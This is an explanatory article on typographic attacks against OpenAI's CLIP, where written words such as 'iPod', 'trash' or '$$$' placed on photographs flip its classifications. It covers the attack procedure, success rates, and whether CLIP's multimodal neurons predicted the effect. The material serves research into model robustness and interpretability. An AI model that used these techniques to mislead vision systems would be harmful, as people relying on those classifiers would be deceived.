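# Typographic attacks on CLIP and whether its multimodal neurons predicted them

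## How CLIP classifies images and how its neurons are studied

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in January 2021. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures from the internet to turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers. CLIP can then sort photographs into categories that nobody trained it to recognise. A user types in the category names, and CLIP returns the one that best matches the picture.

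A typographic attack places written words in an image so that a model answers according to the words instead of the object. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported such attacks on CLIP, along with neurons that respond both to pictures of a concept and to its written name. In one example, CLIP classified an apple with a paper tag marked "iPod" as an iPod. One interpretation is that the neurons predicted this result. Another is that anyone who knew CLIP could read would have expected it, and a third is that CLIP made no real mistake, since the picture did contain the word. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing how CLIP arrives at an answer and what researchers mean when they say that a neuron responds to something.

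### Training on images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The image side turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text side turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. Cosine similarity measures how well the two match by scaling both vectors to length one, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

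Each training batch contains N images and their N captions, which form N² possible image-caption pairs, N of them correct and N² − N wrong. Training adjusts both networks to raise the scores of the correct pairs and lower those of the wrong ones. In effect, the networks learn to pick each image's caption from the N captions in the batch, and each caption's image from the N images. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, each choice has 32,768 options. The method is called "contrastive" because it contrasts correct pairs with wrong ones.

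CLIP can lower its training error by using any feature that helps tell a picture's caption from the other captions, whether that feature is a shape, a style of drawing or a word on a sign. If the caption of a photograph of a shop repeats the name over the door, for example, a network that can recognise the letters can use them to match the photograph to its caption.

### Two kinds of image network

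Radford and colleagues built CLIP's image encoder in two designs. The difference matters because the multimodal neurons reported in 2021 were found in one design, while much of the later work on mechanism studied the other.

The older design is the ResNet, a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the picture, then more filters across the results, layer after layer. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that marks where its pattern occurs. In GoogLeNet, an earlier convolutional network, the first layers detect edges and the later ones detect textures, patterns and parts of objects, according to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017). Goh and colleagues used the word "neuron" for one channel of the last convolutional layer. They looked at four CLIP models and concentrated on a mid-sized one, RN50x4, partly because one of their main tools worked badly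 on the largest models, for reasons they could not establish. OpenAI describes RN50x4 as a standard ResNet-50 scaled up by a factor of four. Its last convolutional layer has about 2,560 channels. A final step takes a weighted average over the positions of the grid and converts the result into the image vector.

The newer design is the vision transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches (32 by 32 pixels in one of the released models, 14 by 14 in another) and turns each patch into a vector. It also adds one position that corresponds to no patch, called the class token. In every layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head calculates how much information every position should receive from every other, then adds the result to that position's running state. After the last layer, the class token's state summarizes the whole image, and a final conversion turns it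 into the image vector. Because each head's output is added to the running state, a researcher can switch off a single head and see how the answer changes. Switching off a component to test whether a behaviour depends on it is called ablation.

### From similarity to percentage

Once training is over, CLIP can classify pictures with no further training, which is why Radford and colleagues call the method zero-shot. It takes four steps:

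1. The image side converts the picture into a vector.
2. The user lists the classes and puts each name into a short description, typically "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on. The text side converts each description into a vector. (The phrase around the name is there because captions on the internet seldom consist of one word.)
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each description.
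4. It multiplies the similarities by a fixed scale and applies the softmax function, which turns them into percentages that add up to 100.

The scale is a number that the networks learned during training along with everything else. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that, and the documentation in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository accordingly describes the output scores as cosine similarities times 100. If $s_k$ is the similarity for class $k$, its share is

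$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes on the list.

If an image's similarities to two classes are 0.28 and 0.25, multiplying them by 100 gives 28 and 25. The softmax depends only on the difference of 3, and $e^3$ is about 20, so the first class gets about 20/21 of the probability, or 95%, and the second gets 5%. A change to the image that swapped the two similarities would move each by only 0.03, but the second class would then get 95%.

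The demonstration in CLIP's repository gives the model a diagram and three descriptions, "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", which receive shares of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. By the formula, the similarity for "a diagram" exceeded that for "a dog" by only about 0.055. In a second demonstration, with a picture from a set of 100 classes, "snake" gets 65% and "turtle" 12%, which corresponds to a similarity gap of less than 0.02. A share like 99% therefore shows only that the picture is somewhat closer to one description than to the others, because the scale magnifies the gap.

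The percentages are also shares among the listed classes only. CLIP has no built-in "none of these" option, and Radford and colleagues list the restriction to the given classes among its limitations. If the class at 0.28 is listed with 999 rivals at 0.25 each, its share drops from 95% to about 2%, although it is still the top answer and the picture is the same. The wording of the list can also change the answer itself. When Radford and colleagues had CLIP sort photographs of faces, it put a worrying number of people under 20 into crime-related or non-human categories. Adding the label "child" reduced that number sharply. Similarly, CLIP can classify an apple as an iPod only if "iPod" is on the list.

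### Linear probes

CLIP can also be used to classify images without its text side, by training a linear probe. A researcher runs labelled photographs through the image side, stores the resulting activations, and fits a simple classifier to them. The classifier learns one weight per activation for each class, and a class's score is the weighted sum of the activations. OpenAI's sample code does this with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on CLIP's image vectors. The probe identifies classes only by number, so the word "dog" plays no part in how it scores the dog class. If a word written in an image shifts a linear probe's prediction toward the thing it names, the text side cannot be the cause, and the word must have changed the image-side activations in the same direction as a picture of that thing would.

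A probe can also show which neurons matter for each class. Goh and colleagues fitted a deliberately sparse probe to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It used three neurons per class on average, few enough for a person to inspect every weight. The probe classified poorly, with the right class among its top five in 56.4% of cases, but its nonzero weights made sense. A neuron for dogs counted in favour of Siberian huskies and cocker spaniels, and a neuron for string instruments counted in favour of violins and banjos.

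Zero-shot classification turns out to be close to the same thing. With the positions in the grid left out of account, Goh and colleagues write the score for an image and a description as

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

Here $x_{\text{img}}$ is the list of neuron activations, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the vector for the description, and $W$ is a fixed table of numbers from training. The product $W x_{\text{text}}$ is a list of weights, one for each neuron. The text side therefore produces the weights that a linear probe would have to learn from labelled examples. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is "somewhat extreme", but they tested it, at least for descriptions of emotions. They took the neuron with the largest weight for an emotion word, artificially raised its activation on a blank image, and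 confirmed that the word's score went up.

### What it takes to say that a neuron responds to something

Researchers have to work out what each neuron in a trained network responds to. To do this for CLIP, Goh and colleagues relied mainly on three sources of evidence.

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If they all show spiders or people in spider costumes, researchers can hypothesize that the neuron responds to things related to spiders.

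Feature visualisation generates an image that activates a neuron, rather than finding an existing one. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) presents it as a way to learn what a network, or part of one, is sensitive to. The procedure typically starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to raise the neuron's activation, changes the pixels a little, and repeats. This tends to produce more noise unless researchers add constraints. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* mentions shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step. Many of CLIP's neurons respond to several quite different kinds of image, so the generated image either overlays them all or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore added a term that steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text, so that each kind of response shows up separately.

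The third source is the most relevant to written labels. Goh and colleagues rendered English words as images, fed them to the image encoder, and recorded which words activated each neuron most. They didn't use the text encoder. All the images show black letters on a white background, which can make different words look misleadingly similar to the model. Images of two words had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, largely for this reason, so the team subtracted the average over 10,000 words before comparing them.

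Descriptions of what a neuron responds to are human judgements. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable, with a margin of error from 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could make no sense of the remaining 6%. Looking only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can also give a one-sided picture of what it usually does. For one neuron, which responded most strongly to the word "Ghana", they collected more than 400 images across the whole range of activation and labelled them without knowing how strongly each had activated it. The strongest activations came from images of flags, country names and similar things. In the middle range, which is far more common in practice, the neuron seemed to respond mostly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

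A more basic limit is that all three methods show only what activates a neuron, not how that activity affects the model's answer. Finding that out requires examining the weights, as in the sparse probe, or intervening on the neuron, for example by ablation.

### Earlier ways to fool an image classifier

By 2021 researchers had known for years how to make image classifiers fail deliberately. The classic method changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. An attacker takes an image $x$ and a wrong class $\hat{y}$, and searches for an image $\hat{x}$ that maximizes the classifier's probability for $\hat{y}$ without changing any pixel of $x$ by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. An attacker with access to the network can calculate which way to change each pixel. The pattern that misleads the network has no meaning that a person could identify.

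In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be invisible. They replaced a small part of the image with a patch optimised over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work wherever somebody put it. They printed the patch as a garish sticker. VGG16, a standard classifier of the time, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Patches optimised on four networks also worked on a fifth not used in the optimisation, although they had to be larger.

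Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's effect to the task. A classifier must give one label even when a photograph contains several objects, so it learns to label the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. An ordinary picture of a toaster, which they tested as a control, was much less effective than the patch, so the presence of a second object does not explain the result. Making the patch requires running an optimisation against a network, whereas a handwritten label needs only pen and paper, as OpenAI noted when it announced the 2021 study.

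## The 2021 experiments with written labels

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* appeared in the online journal *Distill* on 4 March 2021, two months after CLIP. Most of the article describes what individual neurons respond to. One section near the end covers the typographic attacks, and a short comparison with a psychological test follows.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

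Goh and colleagues centered the article on a comparison with neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported in *Nature* that some neurons in the human brain respond to one person, whatever form the picture takes. The best-known of these neurons responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name, but not to other names.

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP while looking through the images that activated each neuron most. It is neuron 244 of RN50x4. The article sets it beside the human example and beside a face-detecting neuron from GoogLeNet, the earlier convolutional network:

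| | Human neuron | CLIP neuron 244 | GoogLeNet neuron 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, spiders | People's faces |
| Drawings | Sketches of Halle Berry | Comics and drawings of Spider-Man, spider icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

The Spider-Man neuron also responds to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man films and comics. A "finance" neuron, number 1330, responds to pictures of piggy banks and, as OpenAI noted in its announcement, to a string of three dollar signs. The words "price" and "cheap" also activate a piggy-bank neuron. A neuron for yellow responds to the colour and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

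As these examples suggest, a neuron can respond to more than one thing and its name. Goh and colleagues measured this in most detail for a Donald Trump neuron. Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images that activated the neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Over 90% of the images that pushed its activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, also activated the neuron, but less. Goh and colleagues therefore compare such neurons to topics, because each responds most to its central subject and more weakly to whatever is associated with it. This matters for the attacks because a word may activate a neuron without naming the object in question.

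It is harder to say how many of CLIP's neurons are multimodal. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of the neurons they sampled to be interpretable, but this meant only that a person could make sense of them, not that they respond to text. CLIP also recognises things for which the team found no neuron. It can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of neurons, such as "California" plus "city", that identifies the city.

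The team also tested how the image side handles written words in general. They used their images of single words to find each word's nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "France" were "French", "Francis", "Paris", "Les" and "Des", and those of "xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation". The image side seems to represent both meaning and spelling, since "Paris" is close to "France" in meaning, while "Francis" mostly shares its letters.

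Some neurons respond to spelling alone. One detects the ending "-ing", and its activation falls roughly as Levenshtein distance increases, meaning the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one string into another. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent text it cannot fully read.

CLIP can also read some words in languages other than English. A neuron for positive feelings responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although OpenAI had filtered the training captions to be English. But the team found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Arabic or Chinese writing instead activates the neurons for the corresponding region of the world.

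### From neurons to handwritten labels

The section on attacks begins with a reminder that CLIP is full of neurons that respond to both images and text. "Given how strongly these neurons react to text, we wonder", Goh and colleagues write, and go on to ask whether handwriting alone could work as an adversarial attack. They call this a hypothesis. To test it, they put wrong labels on several common objects and recorded how CLIP classified them among the ImageNet classes. (This is the order of the argument in print. The list of contributions credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with proposing the attacks.)

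The best-known of these objects is a Granny Smith apple labeled "iPod", which the zero-shot classifier identified as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP was more confident in this answer than in its answer for the apple without the label. CLIP's percentages are shares among the listed classes, so the higher figure means that "iPod" scored further above the other classes than the correct class had without the label. It doesn't mean that CLIP had stronger evidence for an iPod than a photograph of one would provide.

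Goh and colleagues tried several labels on the apple and reported that the labels "often" change the classification. Vice's *ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* made the stronger claim that they always do. Goh and colleagues describe the physical examples as a proof of concept that gives little idea of how often the attack succeeds, so they automated it.

Goh and colleagues also compared the labels with two older physical attacks, the adversarial patch (a printed sticker that made a classifier report a toaster) and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from every angle. Unlike either of these, a written label is simple enough for a six-year-old to make. However, they say that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. Their experiments don't establish this, because they reported attacks on CLIP but none on a network without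 such neurons.

### The automated test

To measure how often the attack works, Goh and colleagues wrote a program that draws a word onto a photograph eight times, always in the same font and the same eight positions, which they chose arbitrarily. This is a heavier intervention than a label on an apple, which shows the word once, although the program changes only about 7% or 8% of the pixels.

In one published example, CLIP's top answers for a photograph of a chihuahua are all dog breeds, with "Chihuahua" at 17.5% and "Miniature Pinscher" at 14.3%. After the program adds the word "pizza", the class "pizza" gets 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" are now also in the top five, so the word raised other foods relative to the dog breeds too. The correct answer had only a small lead in the original photograph, which may have made it an easy target. In another example,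 a meerkat with "iPod" written across it gets 95.5% for "iPod", 0.4% for "remote control" and 0.2% for "meerkat".

For the systematic test, the team used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and the model RN50x4. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the top answer, and did not count images that the classifier had already put in that class. Before the program added any text, 74.2% of the answers were correct. (The sparse three-neuron probe did far worse than that, so the classifier under attack here must have been a fuller one.) Against a linear probe, the results included the following:

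| Target class | Attack text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | "\$\$\$" | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These results are for a linear probe, so the words must have affected CLIP's image encoder. Chelsea Voss, who investigated the attacks for the team, confirmed that they also work on the zero-shot classifier. The highest success rate the article mentions is 97%, for an attack that changed around 7% of the pixels. Goh and colleagues consider this competitive with the adversarial patch, but note that the patch experiments used a different model.

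The rates include both photographs the classifier had got right before the attack and photographs it had already got wrong. This makes little difference for "trash". Out of 1,000 photographs, the classifier got about 258 wrong from the start. Even if the attack succeeded on all of these, it must also have succeeded on about 696 of the 742 the classifier had got right, which is 94%. For the dollar signs, the same calculation shows only that the attack overturned between 14% and 49% of the correct answers.

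Later researchers have avoided this problem by starting only from photographs that the model classifies correctly. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) does so, and otherwise follows the 2021 protocol for placing the text. It tests 579 attack texts on OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and ranks them by how often they cause any wrong answer. Goh and colleagues used a stricter criterion in 2021, counting only one chosen wrong answer for each word. If "meow" had made the model classify a teapot as a tabby cat, they would have counted a failure, because the target was a Siamese cat. The share of photographs that a word caused the model to misclassify may therefore be higher than their figures.

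Press coverage made the attack look more reliable than these numbers show. Vice wrote that CLIP mistook pictures of a dog, a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and vaulted ceilings for piggy banks when dollar signs were drawn over them. The pictures that circulated were successful attacks, but against the linear probe, at least, the dollar signs failed on nearly two thirds of the photographs tested.

### Two ways of finding attack texts

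Goh and colleagues found some of the words in the table by searching CLIP's neurons by hand for ones that seemed sensitive to particular kinds of text. They found the attacks for piggy bank, waste container and Siamese cat this way. The neuron behind the waste-container attack responds to pictures of waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". It also responds to necklaces, for no obvious reason.

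The team found other words without looking at neurons, by running a brute-force search through all the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked as attacks on their own. The search produced rifle, pizza, radio, iPod, shark and library. So iPod, the word on the famous apple, came from trying out class names, and anyone with the model and the list of classes could have found it the same way.

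The two methods produced different kinds of text. A class name is an obvious text to try in an attack on its own class, such as "pizza" to make a classifier answer "pizza". The three texts derived from neurons don't name their targets, so someone who tried only class names would not have found them. "Trash" is related to a waste container, "meow" to a cat, and three dollar signs to a piggy bank through the general subject of money.

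Neither method clearly produced more effective attacks. The texts that came from neurons include the most successful one in the table and the two least successful, with "shark" in between. A fair comparison would also need to include the failures, but Goh and colleagues do not say how many class names they tried besides the ones they list as effective, or how many promising neurons led to texts that did nothing. Since the published words are the successes from both searches, their success rates are weak evidence of how well an arbitrary word would work.

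### Colour words in the wrong colour

The article's final experiment adapts the Stroop test from psychology, which dates from 1935. In that test, people see the name of a colour printed in a different colour, such as the word "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. They are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and the ink agree.

Goh and colleagues gave CLIP images of this kind, had it choose a colour by zero-shot classification, and reported a very high error rate. According to a set of slides on *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the descriptions it chose from had the form "my favorite word, written in the color ___". CLIP does the same amount of computation for every image and can't take longer over a difficult one, as a person can, so any interference between word and colour has to show up as errors.

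Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They generated 495,000 images, combining 11 colour names with 10 letter colours and 9 background colours, and varied the font, size and position of the word. They also tried five ways of wording the descriptions. The results show how often CLIP's answer matched each of the three colours in the image:

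| Description (with the colour filled in) | Letter colour | Written colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word is written in ___ font" | 2.4% | 59.5% | 38.0% |
| "My favorite word, written in the color ___" | 2.0% | 61.0% | 37.0% |
| "The color of the background is ___" | 1.7% | 59.6% | 38.6% |
| The colour name alone | 1.1% | 77.1% | 21.8% |
| "The text says ___" | 0.8% | 85.2% | 14.0% |

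The wording makes some difference, since "The text says" produces the most answers that match the written word. But descriptions of the letters and of the background produce almost identical results, so CLIP seems to make little use of the part of the sentence that specifies which colour is meant. The 2021 wording does not explain the 2021 result, because the best alternative improved accuracy at identifying the colour of the letters by less than half a percentage point.

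Arias and colleagues also tested CLIP with a white background, which is closer to the original Stroop test. CLIP named the written colour in 81.1% of cases, the colour of the letters in 16.7%, and some other colour in the rest. When it didn't name the written colour, it usually named the colour of the letters, so the letters' colour does affect the final scores, but the word usually outweighs it. A coloured background also outweighs it, perhaps because letters cover so little of the image.

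Arias and colleagues then looked for the neurons involved. They found some that respond to a particular colour whether it appears as a written word, in the letters or in the background. These neurons are in fairly early layers of CLIP's image encoder, whereas Goh and colleagues had surveyed only the last convolutional layer. Neurons that respond only to a colour's written name become more common towards the end of the network.

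Colour words interfere with CLIP's judgement of ink colour mainly because CLIP recognises what they mean. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether letters of any kind would have the same effect by scrambling them. With real colour words in conflicting ink, CLIP identified the ink in about 20% of images and the word in 97.8%. With scrambled words in the same font, size, position and ink, about 78% of its answers matched the ink. Changes in font size, weight and contrast made little difference as long as the word remained legible. Once it was illegible, CLIP named the colour accurately.

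The same study offers a reason for the imbalance. Teker and colleagues compared CLIP's image vectors for plain colours, grey words and coloured words. Adding different words to the plain colours moved the vectors much further apart than adding different colours to the grey words. When they then altered the vectors directly, shifting a vector in a direction associated with words reliably changed which answer CLIP preferred, while shifts associated with colours had far less effect. This is evidence about image vectors as a whole, not about any particular neuron.

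SigLIP-2, a newer pair of image and text networks with a different training objective, did worse than CLIP. It identified every word but only 5% to 6% of the conflicting ink colours, below the 10% expected from random guessing among the ten colours. Teker and colleagues also tested six open models that answer questions in free text, the newest from 2024. Asked "What color is the word in this image?", Kosmos-2 never reported the ink colour, and LLaVA reported it in 54.4% of the conflicting cases. They had made this question ambiguous on purpose, so they also gave Qwen2-VL instructions that explicitly asked for the ink colour. With a short instruction, 60.0% of its answers were correct. With a longer one that told it to ignore the written word, 31.1% were correct, possibly because mentioning the word drew attention to it. Across nine further wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

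## The view that the neurons gave the prediction

Goh and colleagues present the neurons before the labels, an order that suggests the neurons were the reason to expect the result. OpenAI made the connection more explicit in its announcement. Its researchers had observed that images of text can often control how active CLIP's neurons are, and they explained CLIP's classification of a dog as a piggy bank as the result of "forcing the finance neuron to fire". They believed that no earlier system had shown this weakness, and they traced it to neurons that respond alike to a thing and its symbols.

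### From a neuron to a class score

The argument has four steps:

1. A neuron adds to the score of a class. The more active the finance neuron is, the higher the score for "piggy bank".
2. The same neuron responds to something a person can write, in this case three dollar signs.
3. Writing dollar signs on a picture therefore activates the neuron and raises the score for "piggy bank", whatever else the picture shows.
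4. If the score rises far enough, "piggy bank" overtakes the correct class.

The first step depends on Goh and colleagues' approximate formula, in which the score is $x_{\text{img}}^{T} W x_{\text{text}}$ divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Here $x_{\text{img}}$ contains the neuron activations, $W$ is a fixed table, and $x_{\text{text}}$ is the description's vector. Before the division, the formula is bilinear, so doubling either the activations or the text vector doubles the result.

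$W$ comes from the step that turns the grid of activations into a single image vector. If $x_i$ lists the activations at position $i$ of the grid, CLIP gives each position a share $A_i$, with all the shares adding up to 1, and computes

$$y = W_o W_v \sum_i A_i\, x_i$$

where $y$ is the image vector and $W_o$ and $W_v$ are tables of numbers from training. If the activations were the same at every position, the shares would make no difference, because an average of identical lists is the same list. The image vector would then be $W_o W_v\, x_{\text{img}}$ (leaving out constant terms), and $W$ would simply be $W_o W_v$ with its rows and columns swapped. In a real photograph the positions differ, and the shares depend on what is in the picture. A written word can therefore also change how much each part of the picture counts, which the approximation ignores.

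Dividing $W x_{\text{text}}$ by the length of the text vector gives a list of weights for each class. Let $w_{a,j}$ be the weight of neuron $j$ for the correct class $a$, and $w_{b,j}$ its weight for the target class $b$. Before the attack, the correct class leads by

$$M = \sum_j x_j\,(w_{a,j} - w_{b,j})$$

If the writing changes the activation of each neuron $j$ by $\Delta_j$, the target class overtakes the correct one when

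$$\sum_j \Delta_j\,(w_{b,j} - w_{a,j}) > M$$

The writing also changes the length of $x_{\text{img}}$, but this length divides every class's score equally, so it cannot affect which class scores highest.

### A dog with dollar signs

The following numbers are invented. They describe a photograph of a dog, with all of CLIP's neurons apart from two lumped together as one.

| | Activation, plain photograph | Activation, with dollar signs | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "piggy bank" |
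|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog neuron | 12 | 12 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Finance neuron | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Everything else | 16 | 16 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

For the plain photograph, the total for "dog" is 12 × 0.1 + 16 × 0.275 = 5.6, and the total for "piggy bank" is 16 × 0.275 = 4.4. Dividing each total by the length of the activations, √(12² + 16²) = 20, gives similarities of 0.28 and 0.22. The gap between them, multiplied by 100, is 6. With only these two classes, "dog" gets a probability of 99.8%.

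The dollar signs raise the finance neuron's activation to 15 and leave the dog neuron's unchanged. The total for "dog" is still 5.6, but "piggy bank" gains 15 × 0.12 = 1.8 and reaches 6.2. Dividing by the length, which is now 25, gives similarities of 0.224 and 0.248, so "piggy bank" gets about 92%.

The answer changes when the finance neuron's activation passes 10, because 10 × 0.12 equals the 1.2 by which "dog" was ahead. If "dog" had been ahead by 2, the same dollar signs would have narrowed the gap without changing the answer. So the argument predicts that the target class will gain on the correct one in every picture but win in only some of them. It doesn't predict how many. It is compatible with the actual rate for dollar signs, a little over a third of the photographs, and with most other rates.

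The example also assumes that the neuron responds to dollar signs drawn over a dog as it does to dollar signs on a blank background. Goh and colleagues had some reason to expect this, because even the neuron for the ending "-ing", one of the less abstract ones, still responded when they changed the font size or rotated the text.

### How much a single neuron counts

The sparse probe is the best evidence that some of the roughly 2,560 neurons have more than a tiny influence on the answer. If none did, activating one would achieve little. With about three neurons per class, the probe's top five answers included the right one 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Goh and colleagues call this poor by modern standards but find it surprising that "such a miserly model can do anything at all". The neurons it used also fell into groups, such as birds, dogs and things found in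 water, that roughly matched ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, which CLIP had never been given.

But the method for fitting a sparse probe penalises it for using many neurons. Its performance shows that a few neurons carry enough information to classify many photographs, which doesn't mean that a classifier with access to all the neurons relies on the same few. The attack experiments used a fuller classifier. Measuring how much it depended on the finance neuron would have required switching that neuron off, and the article reports no such test.

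Some evidence also suggests that the formula connects neurons with the right descriptions. Goh and colleagues picked a neuron and used a program to search for the text that gave it the highest score. For a neuron that responds to sleepiness, the results included "in a deep sleep". For one that responds to shock, they included a phrase about shocked eyes after a scare. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the best from a set of 28.

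They use the word "predictions" for the formula itself, and promise to test whether it "makes correct predictions". Their test, with emotion words and a blank image, supports the claim that a neuron can add to a class's score. The image contained no writing, so the test doesn't show whether a word on a busy photograph activates the same neuron strongly enough to matter.

### Attack texts that do not name their targets

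The best argument for this view is that three attack texts came from looking at neurons and do not name their target classes. The finance neuron gave researchers a particular reason to try three dollar signs, which they would not have had if they had known only that CLIP could read.

A fair objection is that anyone could connect "meow" with cats, "trash" with a waste container, or dollar signs with piggy banks from their meaning alone, without looking at a neuron. The neurons may still have helped by narrowing the choice. Someone working from meaning alone could also have proposed "purr", "litter" or "savings", and would have had to try them all to find out which ones CLIP responds to. But Goh and colleagues did not compare words taken from neurons with words that people would guess, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

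The "meow" example is weaker evidence than it first appears. ImageNet has several classes for domestic cats, and the meaning of "meow" gives no reason to expect a Siamese cat rather than a tabby, though a neuron might have. However, the article describes the neurons behind the dollar signs and "trash" but not the one behind "meow". That neuron may have pointed to Siamese cats in particular, or it may have responded to cats in general and the team tried the word to see which breed ranked highest.

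An attack that could be explained only by the neurons would answer the objection better. The waste-container neuron also responds to necklaces, which have nothing to do with trash. "Necklace" is an ImageNet class too. If the neuron adds to its score, then writing "trash" on a photograph should also make "necklace" more likely, which no one would guess from the meaning of the word. Goh and colleagues found other neurons with odd combinations. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to both actors and velociraptors, and an angel neuron responds to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. They suspect that some of these combinations began with a superficial overlap, such as shared letters, though they haven't ruled out coincidence. They report no attacks based on these combinations. If writing "actor" on a photograph had made CLIP label it a dinosaur, that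 would have been much stronger evidence for this view than "meow".

### A limit that could prove false

The second argument for the view is that Goh and colleagues said where the attacks should fail. They write that typographic attacks "only work for models with multimodal neurons", which would be false if a written label regularly fooled a network without such neurons. For example, GoogLeNet's face-detecting neuron has no significant response to text, so writing "face" on a picture should not activate it or change the score of any class that depends on it.

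The claim would be hard to refute in practice, because Goh and colleagues also allow that earlier models may contain undiscovered multimodal neurons. If a label fooled one of those models, a defender could reply that it must have had such neurons. For a fair test, researchers would have to examine the model's neurons and commit to an answer on whether any are multimodal before trying any labels.

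A more serious problem is that the claim does not follow from the argument. The four steps show that a neuron responding to both dollar signs and piggy banks is enough for an attack, but not that one is necessary. Whether the target class overtakes the correct one depends on the sum over all neurons. A thousand neurons that each respond slightly to a word can change that sum as much as one that responds strongly, even if none of them would look multimodal to a person inspecting it. CLIP itself seems to store some concepts this way. OpenAI suspected, for example, that information about San Francisco was spread over many neurons.

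The argument is stronger in the other direction, where it implies that labels should fool any model that has these neurons and uses them to classify. Goh and colleagues had a possible test case, an earlier experimental version of CLIP that its developers had given them. This version was trained to produce captions word by word instead of matching images with captions, and its neurons seemed similar to those of the released models. Goh and colleagues do not report trying labels on it.

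### Later claims for the method

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the article and had since left OpenAI to help start the AI company Anthropic, came closest to calling the result a prediction. A couple of weeks after the article appeared, Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* and asked whether the apple with the "iPod" label raised an important concern about reliability. Olah called it a fun discovery, thought that some people might be overestimating it as a safety concern, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it had a fairly easy solution. He considered it important instead because researchers who interpret neural networks can easily fool themselves, so it is valuable to turn an interpretation into "a concrete prediction about how a system will behave".

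Olah was describing a check on the researchers' understanding. If they are right about what the neurons respond to, certain labels should work, and success with those labels is a reason to trust their account of the neurons. This is a more modest claim than saying that studying the neurons had alerted anyone to a danger. He also didn't say that the team had written down a prediction before anyone tried a label. When Wiblin asked whether this kind of research had helped anyone anticipate and prevent a failure, Olah said it had caught some causes for concern, but he didn't know of a case where this had led to a better system.

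Elsewhere in the interview, Olah did argue that interpretability can reveal problems nobody was looking for. He said that tests cover only the situations someone thought to test, whereas looking inside a model can reveal others. His main example was CLIP's neurons for almost every trait protected by American anti-discrimination law, including pregnancy and parenthood. He also said he would never have guessed that about 5% of the last layer deals with geography. The iPod label came up only because Wiblin asked about it.

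In its announcement, OpenAI similarly said it believed that interpretability tools may help practitioners "preempt potential problems" by discovering associations "ahead of time". This is the most direct claim of foresight in OpenAI's account, but it comes in the passage on bias, after examples such as a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. The same reasoning applies to written labels, since in both cases an association inside the model suggests how the model might behave. But OpenAI did not cite the labels as an example of a problem its tools had found in advance.

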